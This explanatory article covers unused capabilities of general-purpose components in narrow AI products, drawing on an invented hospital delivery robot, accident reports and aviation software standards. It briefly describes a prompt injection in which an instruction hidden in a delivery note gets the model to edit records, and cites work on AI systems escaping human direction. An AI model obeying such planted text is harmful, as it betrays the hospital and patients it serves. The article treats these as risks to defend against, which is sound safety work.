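# Unused capabilities of general-purpose components in narrow AI products

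## What an unused capability is and when it matters

Many artificial intelligence (AI) products do one narrow job with parts that can do much more. A shop's customer service chatbot, for instance, may run on a general language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text of its own. The same model can write software, translate a contract or discuss medicines. The shop didn't ask for these abilities, but they come with the model. Similar surpluses exist in software tools with hundreds of functions and in robot bases with more speed, sensors and reach than their job requires.

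The *integrator* is the company that builds a narrow AI product from other companies' components and is responsible for the result. A *supplier*, such as a model developer or chip maker, makes a component. A *general-purpose component* is a reusable model, software tool or physical device that its supplier made for many uses, only some of which the product needs. A *latent capability* is anything a component can do that the product does not need, whether or not anyone has noticed it. What the product needs depends on its *intended use*, which is the task, users and setting for which the integrator offers it.

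Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines similar terms. A "downstream provider" is a company that integrates a model into an AI system, even if it made the model itself. A product's "intended purpose" depends partly on its sales material, along with its instructions and technical documentation, so a careless brochure can widen the range of uses an integrator is responsible for. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This definition covers the use of many capabilities that no manual mentions.

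*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the account of capability in Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) as saying that a system can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". By that test, a chatbot that declines to discuss medicines may still be capable of discussing them, since a refusal is not evidence that an attempt would fail.

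### Why integrators buy more than they need

Building on a general model saves work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the teams behind 20 AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using software tools. All 20 were in production or on trial with real users. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the inner workings private. Fourteen used a model off the shelf, with no further training. Two teams said that such models already met their needs. Teams also said that further training took a lot of effort, which they would have to repeat whenever the supplier released a new version. Even a model that was expensive to run seemed cheap compared with the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and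 towards the Americas, so it is better evidence of why companies buy general models than of how many do.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 position paper, describes the typical agent as a set of prompts and controls that confine a generalist model to a small part of its skills. It estimates that running a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. It also presents the opposing view that the larger of two models from the same generation will always do better at a task involving general language, because it understands language more broadly.

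The disagreement matters for narrow products because people do not phrase their requests narrowly. When a nurse asks whether "the stuff for bed nine's chest" ever turned up, the product has to recognise a question about a delivery. Some capabilities that seem unused may be needed to understand requests like this.

In conventional software, an integrator's engineers write each function the product offers. A language model already has the functions, so the engineers instead draw out the ones they want and hold back the rest. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the developer as going from "capability implementer" to "capability restrictor".

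### An invented example: the hospital robot

Suppose a company builds a robot that carries medicines between hospital wards and answers questions about deliveries. The company buys a general language model and two connectors, software that lets the model reach the hospital's patient records and its messaging system. It installs them on a mobile base with a camera, a microphone and an arm.

| Component | What the deliveries need | What else it can do |
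|---|---|---|
| Language model | Understand questions about deliveries and answer them | Advise on doses, interpret symptoms, write software, draft letters |
| Patient-record connector | Look up a patient's ward and bed | Read diagnoses and test results, edit entries |
| Messaging connector | Tell ward staff that a delivery has arrived | Write to anyone, including outside addresses, and attach files |
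| Mobile base | Drive at walking pace between the pharmacy and the wards | Drive faster, enter other parts of the building, push objects |
| Camera and microphone | Avoid obstacles, pick up spoken questions | Record patients and staff, send the recordings elsewhere |
| Arm | Place a sealed medicine box on a counter | Open doors and cupboards, pick up other items, press buttons on equipment |

Nothing in the right-hand column is harmful in itself, and another customer might want any of it. If the hospital later has the robot operate the lifts, pressing buttons moves to the middle column. Some entries matter mainly in combination. Reading test results and emailing an outside address are both ordinary office functions, but a product that can do both can send a patient's results outside the hospital.

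### Unneeded, unintended and broken functions

The record connector can edit entries because its supplier wrote and documented that function and sells it to customers who want it. The delivery robot has no use for it. The function resembles what aviation engineers call *deactivated code*, which developers knowingly leave in a program but do not intend to run in a given configuration. The supplier's manual is a good place to start looking for capabilities like this.

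A function that nobody intended will not be in the manual, so the integrator can find it only by inspection or testing. For example, a programmer at the company that makes the mobile base might have forgotten to remove a test command that overrides the speed limit. Aviation engineers call code that traces to no requirement *extraneous code*, and they call it *dead code* only if it also cannot run in any operational configuration. A test command that still works is therefore extraneous but not dead. Medical-device makers use the term *software of unknown provenance*, or SOUP, for software that they did not develop for the device or for which they lack adequate development records. If a component is SOUP, they may be unable to tell a forgotten function from a deliberate one.

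Suppose instead that the robot takes insulin to the wrong ward. This is a defect in a function the product needs, and an integrator that tests the product against its requirements has a fair chance of catching it. Those tests may all pass without ever exercising the edit function or the forgotten speed command.

NASA's software engineering handbook classifies software behaviour by whether it is required and whether it works. Required behaviour that does not work is a defect. Behaviour that works but appears in no requirement is a "good surprise". According to the handbook, engineers often overlook good surprises because they concentrate on things with harmful effects. Its example is a back door that helps developers and testers but can later become a security weakness. There are also bad surprises, such as a crash because nobody specified what should happen after an error. Unused capabilities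 are mostly good surprises, but an integrator has two sets of requirements to compare them with, the component supplier's and the product's. For example, the requirements for a connector used in a robot may include editing patient records, while the robot's own requirements do not.

### From ability to harm

Most latent capabilities never hurt anyone, and an integrator that tried to address all of them would not ship a product. Aviation offers a workable standard. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway explain three "Overarching Properties" that a working group drew up as a general basis for approving aircraft systems. One of these, Innocuity, requires that any part of a system not needed for the defined intended behaviour have no "unacceptable impact", meaning one that compromises the safety assessment. The maker may keep such a part if it can show that the part has no such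 impact.

Showing that requires tracing the three steps by which an ability could do damage. The robot's ability to edit patient records can illustrate them.

1. The component can do it. The record connector includes an edit function.
2. Something triggers it. A user might do so innocently, as when a nurse asks the robot to correct an allergy entry while it is on the ward. An attacker might hide an instruction in the text of a delivery note, which the model then follows. A fault might turn a read command into an edit command. Or a supplier's update might switch on a function that used to be off.
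3. The product lets the result reach the world. The hospital has given the robot's account permission to save changes to records.

The integrator can intervene at any step, by ordering a connector with no edit function, screening requests and incoming text, or giving the robot a read-only account. Any one of these prevents the harm if it works. The integrator also needs to check updates at every step, because a new version can add an ability, trigger an existing one, or widen access.

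*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, makes a similar distinction for a much larger danger, AI systems that escape human direction. It separates what a system is able to do from its *affordances*, the resources and openings it has for affecting the world, and from its *permissions*, the actions it has authority to take. A system might be able to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish any. Without access to email, it cannot send any, however well it writes. The playbook recommends cutting affordances and permissions down to what the task strictly requires, partly because experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and at what level. An integrator has the same reason to look beyond the component, since it can often establish what the robot's account is allowed to do long before it can establish what the model could do with that account.

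Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed work this way. One team's agent, which helps engineers with faults in live systems, writes bug reports for them to review but cannot change the systems itself.

The third step gives less protection when the harm comes through an output the product needs. The robot has to speak to people, so if a patient asks how many tablets to take and the model answers wrongly, the patient will hear the wrong answer. A read-only account would not prevent this. For that kind of harm, the integrator has to rely on the two earlier steps.

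### Why a learned model is different

In ordinary software, a function usually has its own lines of code. An engineer with the source can find them, see what calls them, and delete or disconnect them. A language model has no separate lines for advising on doses or drafting letters. All its abilities come from the same *weights* (parameters), and nobody wrote them one by one. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace this to developers training general models on a broad objective, such as filling in missing words, with no particular use in mind. There may therefore be no clear answer to whether the supplier "intended" its model to interpret symptoms, which blurs the distinction between intended and unintended functions that works well enough for the record connector.

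Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, looked for parts of a model that serve only one ability. They examined 939,008 neurons, the small computing units inside a network, across three open models and measured how much of each neuron's activity went to a single field. They then switched off the 2 percent most specific to that field and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of neurons at random. For broad academic fields such as biomedicine or the humanities, no neuron had more than 60 percent of its activity in a single field. Yet a simple classifier could identify the field from the model's internal activity more than 85 percent of the time, so the information was present but not held in neurons of its own.

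Languages were much easier to separate. In the largest of the three models, switching off the Chinese neurons severely damaged its Chinese and left its English almost unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text, because Chinese and English use largely different symbols, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar. Computer code also had its own neurons, but switching them off cut scores on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than the random comparison did. If an integrator used this method to remove programming from the robot's model, the robot might no longer count boxes reliably.

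Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found more separation in another part of the network, the attention heads, which pass information between positions in a text. Switching off as few as five heads could cut performance on a target ability by up to 60 percent, while unrelated tasks were largely unaffected. But when the team kept only the heads specific to a task and switched off most of the others, the model did that task badly, and some heads served many abilities. So an ability can depend heavily on a few heads without being contained in them. Both experiments required access to the inside of the model, which the buyer of a closed model does not get.

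A general model also doesn't come with a complete list of what it can do. Wang and colleagues contrast it with a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, where the evaluator knows what the inputs look like and what counts as a right answer. A general model accepts almost any input and has no single target. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) used one model to invent tasks for another and found thousands of capabilities, but it describes even a fraction of the full range as hard to characterise precisely. With conventional software, too, engineers cannot list every cause of unexpected behaviour in a system, as NASA concedes, but they can at least read the code.

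All this makes the integrator's goal easier to state than to reach. Zhang and colleagues write it as a condition on probabilities. Let *M* be the model, *C* the constraints the developer has added and *T* the set of tasks the product should do. Then, for an input *a* and a task *t*,

P<sub>M</sub>((a, t) | C) > 0 when *t* is in *T*, and P<sub>M</sub>((a, t) | C) = 0 when it is not.

The requirement for needed tasks is too weak for a real product, since a robot that answered one delivery question in a thousand would satisfy it. The requirement for all other tasks is so strong that testing cannot confirm it, because no finite number of refused requests can establish a probability of exactly zero, and the tester does not have a full list of the tasks outside *T*.

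In computer security, the usual safeguard against excess capability is *least privilege*, the rule that each part of a system gets only the access and functions its task requires. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) observe that language models are almost never deployed this way. Instead, every customer gets the same model with the same weights. They argue that safety training, output filters and steering during use change the model's output but leave the underlying ability in the weights, where some prompts may still elicit it.

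### Four responses

An integrator that finds a latent capability it cannot accept can respond in four broad ways. It can remove the capability, by having the supplier leave the edit function out of the record connector or by altering the language model. It can leave the capability in the component but contain it with restricted permissions or a *wrapper* (software that limits inputs, outputs or the functions anyone can call). It can rely on the supplier's evidence, such as test results or development records, that the capability is harmless or already blocked. Or it can choose another component, such as a smaller model or a mobile base with no arm.

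## Accident reports: unneeded functions that ran

An integrator has to decide whether an unused function deserves any attention before deciding whether to remove or contain it. Official accident reports show how an ordinary unused function can do serious damage. Three of the best-documented cases concern a rocket, a stockbroker and a free software library for logging. None involved AI. In each, engineers had written the function on purpose, and somebody had once wanted it.

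### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a function that served no purpose after lift-off.

The function belonged to the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Before launch, the system has to determine which way is down and which is north by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation. This process, called alignment, assumes that the rocket is standing still. Once the rocket moves, the calculation treats the movement as sensor error, and its results are meaningless.

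Ariane 5 took the unit almost unchanged from Ariane 4. On Ariane 4, the unit entered flight mode nine seconds before launch. If the countdown stopped in the next few seconds, a normal alignment would take another 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close. The engineers therefore kept alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would match. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board presumed that changing software that worked well had seemed unwise.

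On Ariane 5, alignment was set to run for about 40 seconds after lift-off. One of the values it calculated depended on horizontal speed, which Ariane 5 built up five times as fast as Ariane 4 did. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value passed that limit and the conversion caused an error.

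The developers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left out the other three, including the one that failed, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

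The error occurred in a useless calculation, but it stopped the unit because the specification required the processor to shut down after any error of this kind. The designers had random hardware failures in mind, and for those it makes sense to switch off the broken unit and use the spare. But the rocket's two units had identical hardware and software and were measuring the same flight. The backup stopped first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

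The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wrote that the error had switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

The design lacked what engineers call *partitioning* between alignment and guidance, a separation that keeps a fault in one part of a system from affecting another. The Board recommended confining errors to the task in which they occur, where feasible. Its first, simpler recommendation was to switch alignment off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software function in flight "unless it is needed". That was probably the easiest fix, although even a small change would have meant rechecking proven software.

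A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would also have exposed the fault. The project originally planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead. One argument was that the units had already passed their own tests.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

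The software was an order router, which took in "parent" orders and filled each by sending one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in place. When Power Peg was in use, a counter tracked the number of shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was complete, but nobody noticed the fault because the function was not in use.

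In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated the old function. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed one of the eight servers. Power Peg remained on that server, and the flag still switched it on.

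When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. In response to 212 parent orders, the router sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally held about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 of them and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in the other 74.

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account in which the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop new orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers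 where it was working, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the accident. Using a new flag might have taken even less effort, since the old code on the eighth server should not have responded to it. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have removed the danger, but Knight was trying to delete it in 2012, and the accident happened because the deletion was incomplete. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

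### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major cyber incidents. The board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes how one optional feature of Log4j caused a worldwide emergency.

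In July 2013, a member of the open-source community asked the Log4j team to support lookups through JNDI, the Java Naming and Directory Interface, and supplied the code. JNDI lets a program fetch data or objects by name, including from another computer. The team reviewed and accepted the code.

Log4j also acted on lookups inside the messages it recorded. Programs often log text that strangers have typed, such as a username, so an attacker could type a lookup that pointed to a server they controlled. When the program logged the text, Log4j would contact that server and could run whatever code came back.

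A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, now known as Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before Apache released its upgrade. Government analysts gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit it.

Few users seem to have needed the feature. The Apache Software Foundation proposed turning JNDI off by default partly because "the large majority are unlikely to be using it". Douglas (2021) proposed the same for Quarkus, another Java project, in *Disabling JNDI by default*, and was "pretty sure" that the vast majority of Quarkus applications had no use for it. These are developers' judgements, since nobody had counted. Apache's first fix left JNDI on and proved incomplete in some configurations, according to the Apache Software Foundation's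 *Apache Log4j CVEs*. Version 2.16.0 then shipped with JNDI switched off (The Register, 2021).

The maintainers also disliked the feature. The blog post *log4j* quotes a complaint that they were taking abuse over something "we all dislike yet needed to keep" so that older programs would keep working. The post argues that they misjudged the trade-off, and that removing the feature would have broken fewer programs than making a critical part of the library 10 percent slower. That is a guess, but plausible if so few people used the feature.

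Apache's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security tests would have missed the flaw, but that an extensive code audit might have found it. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have found it in 2013, but the volunteers did not have the resources for one. In 2016, speakers at the Black Hat security conference showed how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run code.

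For Apache, the easiest preventive step was to ship the feature switched off. An integrator could have deleted a single file, JndiLookup.class, or stopped its servers from connecting to unknown outside addresses. Security engineers took both measures, among others, in the emergency of December 2021. But the integrator first had to know that it had Log4j, which often came inside some other component. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. People still download vulnerable versions millions of times a month, according to data from the software company Sonatype reported in Woollacott (2026), *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable*.

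### How the triggers differ

| | Ariane 501 | Knight Capital | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused ability | Aligning the guidance unit after lift-off | Sending orders through Power Peg | Fetching data and code through JNDI |
| Trigger | A faster trajectory | A missed server and a reused flag | Text from an attacker |
| Missing barrier | Separation between alignment and guidance | An automatic stop on excess orders | A block on lookups in untrusted text |
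| Cheapest step | Switch alignment off at lift-off | Use a new flag or check the installation | Ship the feature switched off |

The alignment function worked the same way on Ariane 5 as it had on Ariane 4; only the trajectory was new. A fault like this is repeatable, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board reported that simulations with the actual flight data reproduced it. An integrator can therefore find such faults by testing under the new conditions, provided that it tests the functions it does not need as well as those it does. If the hospital robot's mobile base came from a warehouse, its years of good service there would be weak evidence of how it behaves in a hospital.

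Knight's new code worked, so more testing of it would not have prevented the accident. The failure occurred because the system on the eighth server differed from the one Knight meant to run. To catch such a mismatch, someone has to inspect the machines after installation and look for what should no longer be there. In its regular reviews, Knight never considered whether it needed controls on unused code.

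A trigger that is rare in normal use gives little protection against attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary users would never supply. Log4j had carried the lookup feature for eight years, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found no confirmed exploitation before December 2021. Within two hours of the flaw's publication, one company saw a spike in scanning for it. The robot's language model has a similar weakness if it follows an instruction hidden in a delivery note, because it too treats text as a command when it should only read it. Removing that ability is harder, though, because a model has no equivalent of JndiLookup.class to delete.

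### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident reports are strongest on how a failure happened. The Ariane investigators recovered both guidance units, read their memories and examined the code. Few claims about unused functions have evidence this good. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no physical evidence and relied on voluntary help from companies and experts. Its 90-day review did not reach some sectors, including medical devices. The SEC was enforcing a rule about risk controls, and its order covers the controls Knight lacked in much more detail than why Knight left Power Peg in place for nine years.

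These reports don't show how often unused functions cause harm. Investigators wrote them because something had gone badly wrong, and an estimate would also have to count the harmless functions, which nobody investigates. Even the number of harmful events can be unknown. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers had generally exploited Log4j less than many experts predicted, but also that no authoritative source on exploitation existed.

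A good safety record can also mislead. The journalist Furniss reported that the Ariane guidance unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches. If those flights were independent and alike, zero failures in 57 would put the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of failure per flight at 1 − 0.05<sup>1/57</sup>, or about 5 percent. But that limit applies only to rockets that fly like Ariane 4, and on the first Ariane 5 trajectory, failure was practically certain.

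Hindsight also makes prevention look easier than it was. Switching off one function is easy once everyone knows which one, but beforehand an engineer would have had to examine all of them. Removing functions also has drawbacks that these reports hardly measure. The 1989 launch team needed the feature that later destroyed Ariane 501, and Knight's trouble began with a clean-up of old code.

Investigators can draw narrower or broader lessons from the same accident. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software" of the guidance unit, while *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treated the loss as a case study in system engineering. Knight had drawn too narrow a lesson from an earlier error. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that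 Knight changed the controls on that system without broadly considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

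## How aviation treats functions it does not need

Aviation regulators expect an aircraft's maker to account for unneeded functions before anything goes wrong. The main document is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, which the US standards body RTCA completed in December 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the standard as ED-12C. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, recognises it in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as an acceptable way to show that software meets the regulations, though not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

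DO-178C sets objectives but does not prescribe a programming language or method. A company applying for approval has to show evidence that it has met each objective. Several of the objectives make it hard for a function to stay in a program without anyone knowing why.

### Tracing code to requirements

Engineers turn what the aircraft system has to do into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then into source code. A compiler translates the source code into the object code that the processor runs. The engineers record how the items at each stage link to those at the stages before and after. They can follow these links forwards to find requirements that have no code, or backwards to find code that has no requirement.

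Software sometimes needs behaviour that no higher-level requirement mentions, such as a self-test at start-up. Developers specify this behaviour in a *derived requirement*. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that they have to record why each derived requirement exists and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. An extra function can therefore be legitimate, as long as the developers have declared it and the safety engineers have considered what it might do.

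People can make mistakes in these links, so DO-178C adds a check that runs the code. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, a process called *structural coverage analysis*. Only tests based on requirements count, because otherwise a programmer could hide the gap left by an unexplained function by writing a test that calls it.

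The tests have to exercise more of the code when a failure would be more serious. *Statement coverage* requires every statement to run at least once. *Decision coverage* also requires every decision to come out both true and false. The strictest measure, *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

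The stricter measure can expose a hidden function that the others miss. Suppose the hospital robot's mobile base follows this rule:

drive if (path clear AND brake released) OR test override

No requirement mentions the override, so the tests leave it off.

| Path clear | Brake released | Test override | Robot drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Off | Yes |
| No | Yes | Off | No |
| Yes | No | Off | No |

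These three tests run the rule and produce both outcomes, so they achieve statement and decision coverage. MC/DC also requires showing that the override can change the result, which takes a fourth test with the path blocked and the override on. The tester has no requirement on which to base that test, so somebody has to explain what the override is for.

A gap in coverage can also mean that the testers forgot a case or that the requirements are incomplete. Some unneeded functions leave no gap. The alignment function that destroyed Ariane 501 had a requirement carried over from Ariane 4, so tests based on that requirement would have exercised it.

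### Dead code and deactivated code

Developers should remove code that serves no requirement and is there by mistake. The previous edition of the standard, DO-178B (1992), applied this rule to dead code, and DO-178C extends it to all extraneous code, such as the robot's test override, which still works. Pothon describes one exception, in which the code may stay in the source files if the developers show that it is absent from the program that will run on the aircraft and that their procedures will keep it out of later releases.

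Deactivated code may stay in the program. A company might, for example, use one program in several aircraft and switch on different functions in each. Such code must trace to a requirement, which distinguishes it from a mistake. Developers must also keep it from running when it should not. Johnson, in *Software Development*, reproduces the DO-178B rule that the design description must explain how developers "ensure that the code cannot be enabled in the target computer".

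DO-178B asked for this explanation but gave no guidance on deactivated code for the design stage. The subject came up mainly when engineers put the program together or had to explain gaps in coverage. Under DO-178C, developers have to identify deactivated code during planning and then design a mechanism to prevent its accidental activation. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, notes that some developers had applied the old standard only to the mechanism that kept the code off. They now have to develop the deactivated code to the standard as well.

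Pothon notes that developers may be able to follow a less demanding level of the standard or do less testing for code that nobody intends to run in any configuration. That makes sense if the code really can't be reached, but reusing one flag was enough to run Knight Capital's old Power Peg function.

By contrast, NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same and advises projects to remove it if possible, after checking that no other process uses it. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion* accepts that removal is sometimes impractical. It gives the unused features of a reused software library as a typical case, and warns that a mission's tests usually skip them because the mission only has to verify its own requirements. The guidance, which focuses on technical risk rather than cost, says engineers should list such features early in the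 project, work out what each one does, and then either remove it or document why it poses no risk to the mission.

An integrator could follow NASA's procedure with the robot's record connector, whose manual lists an edit function. The integrator would also need the supplier's requirements to apply DO-178C's categories.

### Why bought-in software is hard to approve

DO-178C sets the software level by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Software is Level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. The same component may therefore need much more evidence in one product than in another.

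Krodel (2001), in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf (COTS) Avionics Software Study*, examined what this meant for software bought ready-made. The FAA paid for the year-long study, which drew on interviews with engineers and vendors in several industries. Krodel calls the result a small snapshot, and some of the interview material remained confidential.

DO-178B, which was then in force, had 66 objectives for level A. Of these, 25 required independence, meaning that someone other than the developer had to do the checking. Level B had 65 objectives, 15 with independence. It omitted the MC/DC objective, a term that many of the vendors did not know. Krodel concluded that COTS products typically did not meet the requirements of either level. Level C was more promising, although an integrator still had to show statement coverage, which is difficult without the supplier's records. Many COTS products could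 comply with level D.

An integrator can try to reconstruct missing records by reverse engineering the component, but Krodel warns that this may take as much work as writing new software and that the reconstructed records may contain errors. Vendors' assurances were a poor substitute for the records, since some vendors stated that their products were "FAA certified" or fully met DO-178B when companies had used them only at level D. One maker of large aircraft avoided the problem by using no COTS software in the products it developed in-house.

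The current edition makes level D easier to meet. According to Pothon, applicants no longer have to submit source code or low-level requirements, which suppliers of COTS software often do not disclose. Higher levels have not been relaxed in this way. RTCA's *SC 240 TOR Rev 5* (2024), the terms of reference for a committee on the subject, lists the use of COTS and open-source software under DO-178C among the topics that needed more guidance. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* gives target dates of June 2026 for a draft supplement, ED-337, and June 2027 for a revised version.

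### Restricting a component

Krodel's concern was that an unneeded or unintended function might disturb a safety function if something activated it by accident.

One remedy is *restriction of functionality*, which means using only a subset of what the component can do. Krodel lists three ways to achieve this:

- run-time checks, which block unwanted calls while the program is running
- design practices, such as a company rule against calling certain functions
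- build-time restrictions, which leave functions out when engineers assemble the program

The requirements for the smaller set of functions can then be the basis for using the component. But the integrator has a new duty: "Additional verification will need to determine that the restrictions are enforced."

That verification is more convincing with some methods than with others. If engineers leave a function out of the build, they can inspect the finished program and confirm that it is missing. A company rule against using the function binds only the company's own programmers, and the function stays in the program, where a fault or an attacker could reach it.

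One avionics company in the survey used a build-time restriction for a level D product. It bought an operating system called RTXC, which let customers choose which functions to load, and used only selected ones. The supplier gave it a user manual and object code but no development records, so the company tested the system against the manual. It did no stress tests. Its engineers were concerned that two tasks with the same priority might run in the same time slice, with unpredictable results, so they gave every task a different priority.

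In a more ambitious case, a supplier to a maker of small aircraft built a level D product on Windows NT, Microsoft's general-purpose operating system, and ran it in a partition within a level C application. The supplier had sold more than 200 units, and the product had been in operation for over three years. Microsoft took no part in the approval and supplied no requirements, design documents or code.

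The company used only the Windows functions it considered suitable for safe operation, but it did not switch off the others. It added a scheme to protect its data. It considered putting a wrapper around parts of the operating system but argued that the data protection already covered its concerns. It stayed with one version, Service Pack 4, for several years and planned to study Microsoft's summary of changes before accepting any upgrade.

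The restriction came from design practice alone, and everything else in Windows NT stayed on the machine. The arguments for accepting this were the low software level, the partition and the data protection. The company expected to need development data from Microsoft before it could use the operating system at a higher software level. It also thought desktop products were generally poor candidates for aircraft. Krodel gives no failure figures for the product, so the case shows that a company could get such a design approved, but not how often the unneeded functions caused trouble.

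### Wrappers and independent monitors

So many people suggested wrappers to Krodel that the study calls the term "a rather convenient word". The study describes three types of wrapper, which protect against different things.

A *porthole wrapper* lets the rest of the system reach the component only through a few interfaces that the integrator has written. On the hospital robot, such an interface might accept a patient's number, return a ward and bed, and reject any other request. It could also check whether the caller has permission. The wrapper protects against incorrect use of the component but does little about what the component does unprompted, such as opening a network connection.

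A *shell wrapper* encloses the component to protect everything around it. To leave no gaps, its designer has to know every way the component can affect the rest of the system. Besides its documented functions, the component may do this through files, shared memory, network connections and the processor time it uses. Krodel considers full protection very difficult without this detailed knowledge, which the buyer of a COTS component usually lacks.

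A *worm wrapper* protects data as it passes through a component. The integrator might encrypt a message before handing it to a communications package and decrypt it at the other end. If the integrator also added an error-detecting code, the receiver could tell if the package had changed "bed 9" to "bed 6". This works for a component that only has to carry the data. A language model has to read a question to answer it, so the integrator cannot hide the content from it.

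Another approach is to add an external monitor, called a *safety bag*, that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification from the main system. It continually checks that the main system is not entering an unsafe state. If a hazardous state occurs, either the monitor or the main system restores a safe one. The monitor's designer needs to know which states are unsafe, but not which unused function or fault might cause them.

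The specification is different because two systems built to the same specification can fail together, as Ariane 501's two guidance units did. Even separate teams may make related mistakes. Krodel discusses *n-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program independently and the system compares the results. Evidence suggested that the teams' errors might not be statistically independent, although the method's supporters had assumed they would be.

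A safety bag also needs a safe state to put the system into. The hospital robot can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying.

### Partitioning

Partitioning, which Ariane 501's guidance unit lacked, can apply to memory and time. *Memory partitioning* prevents one program from harming another's code or data. *Time partitioning* prevents one program from disrupting another's timing, for instance by using so much of the processor that the other finishes late. In 1999 the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a demanding criterion for both, that a partitioned system should contain faults as well as a system in which every partition has its own computer.

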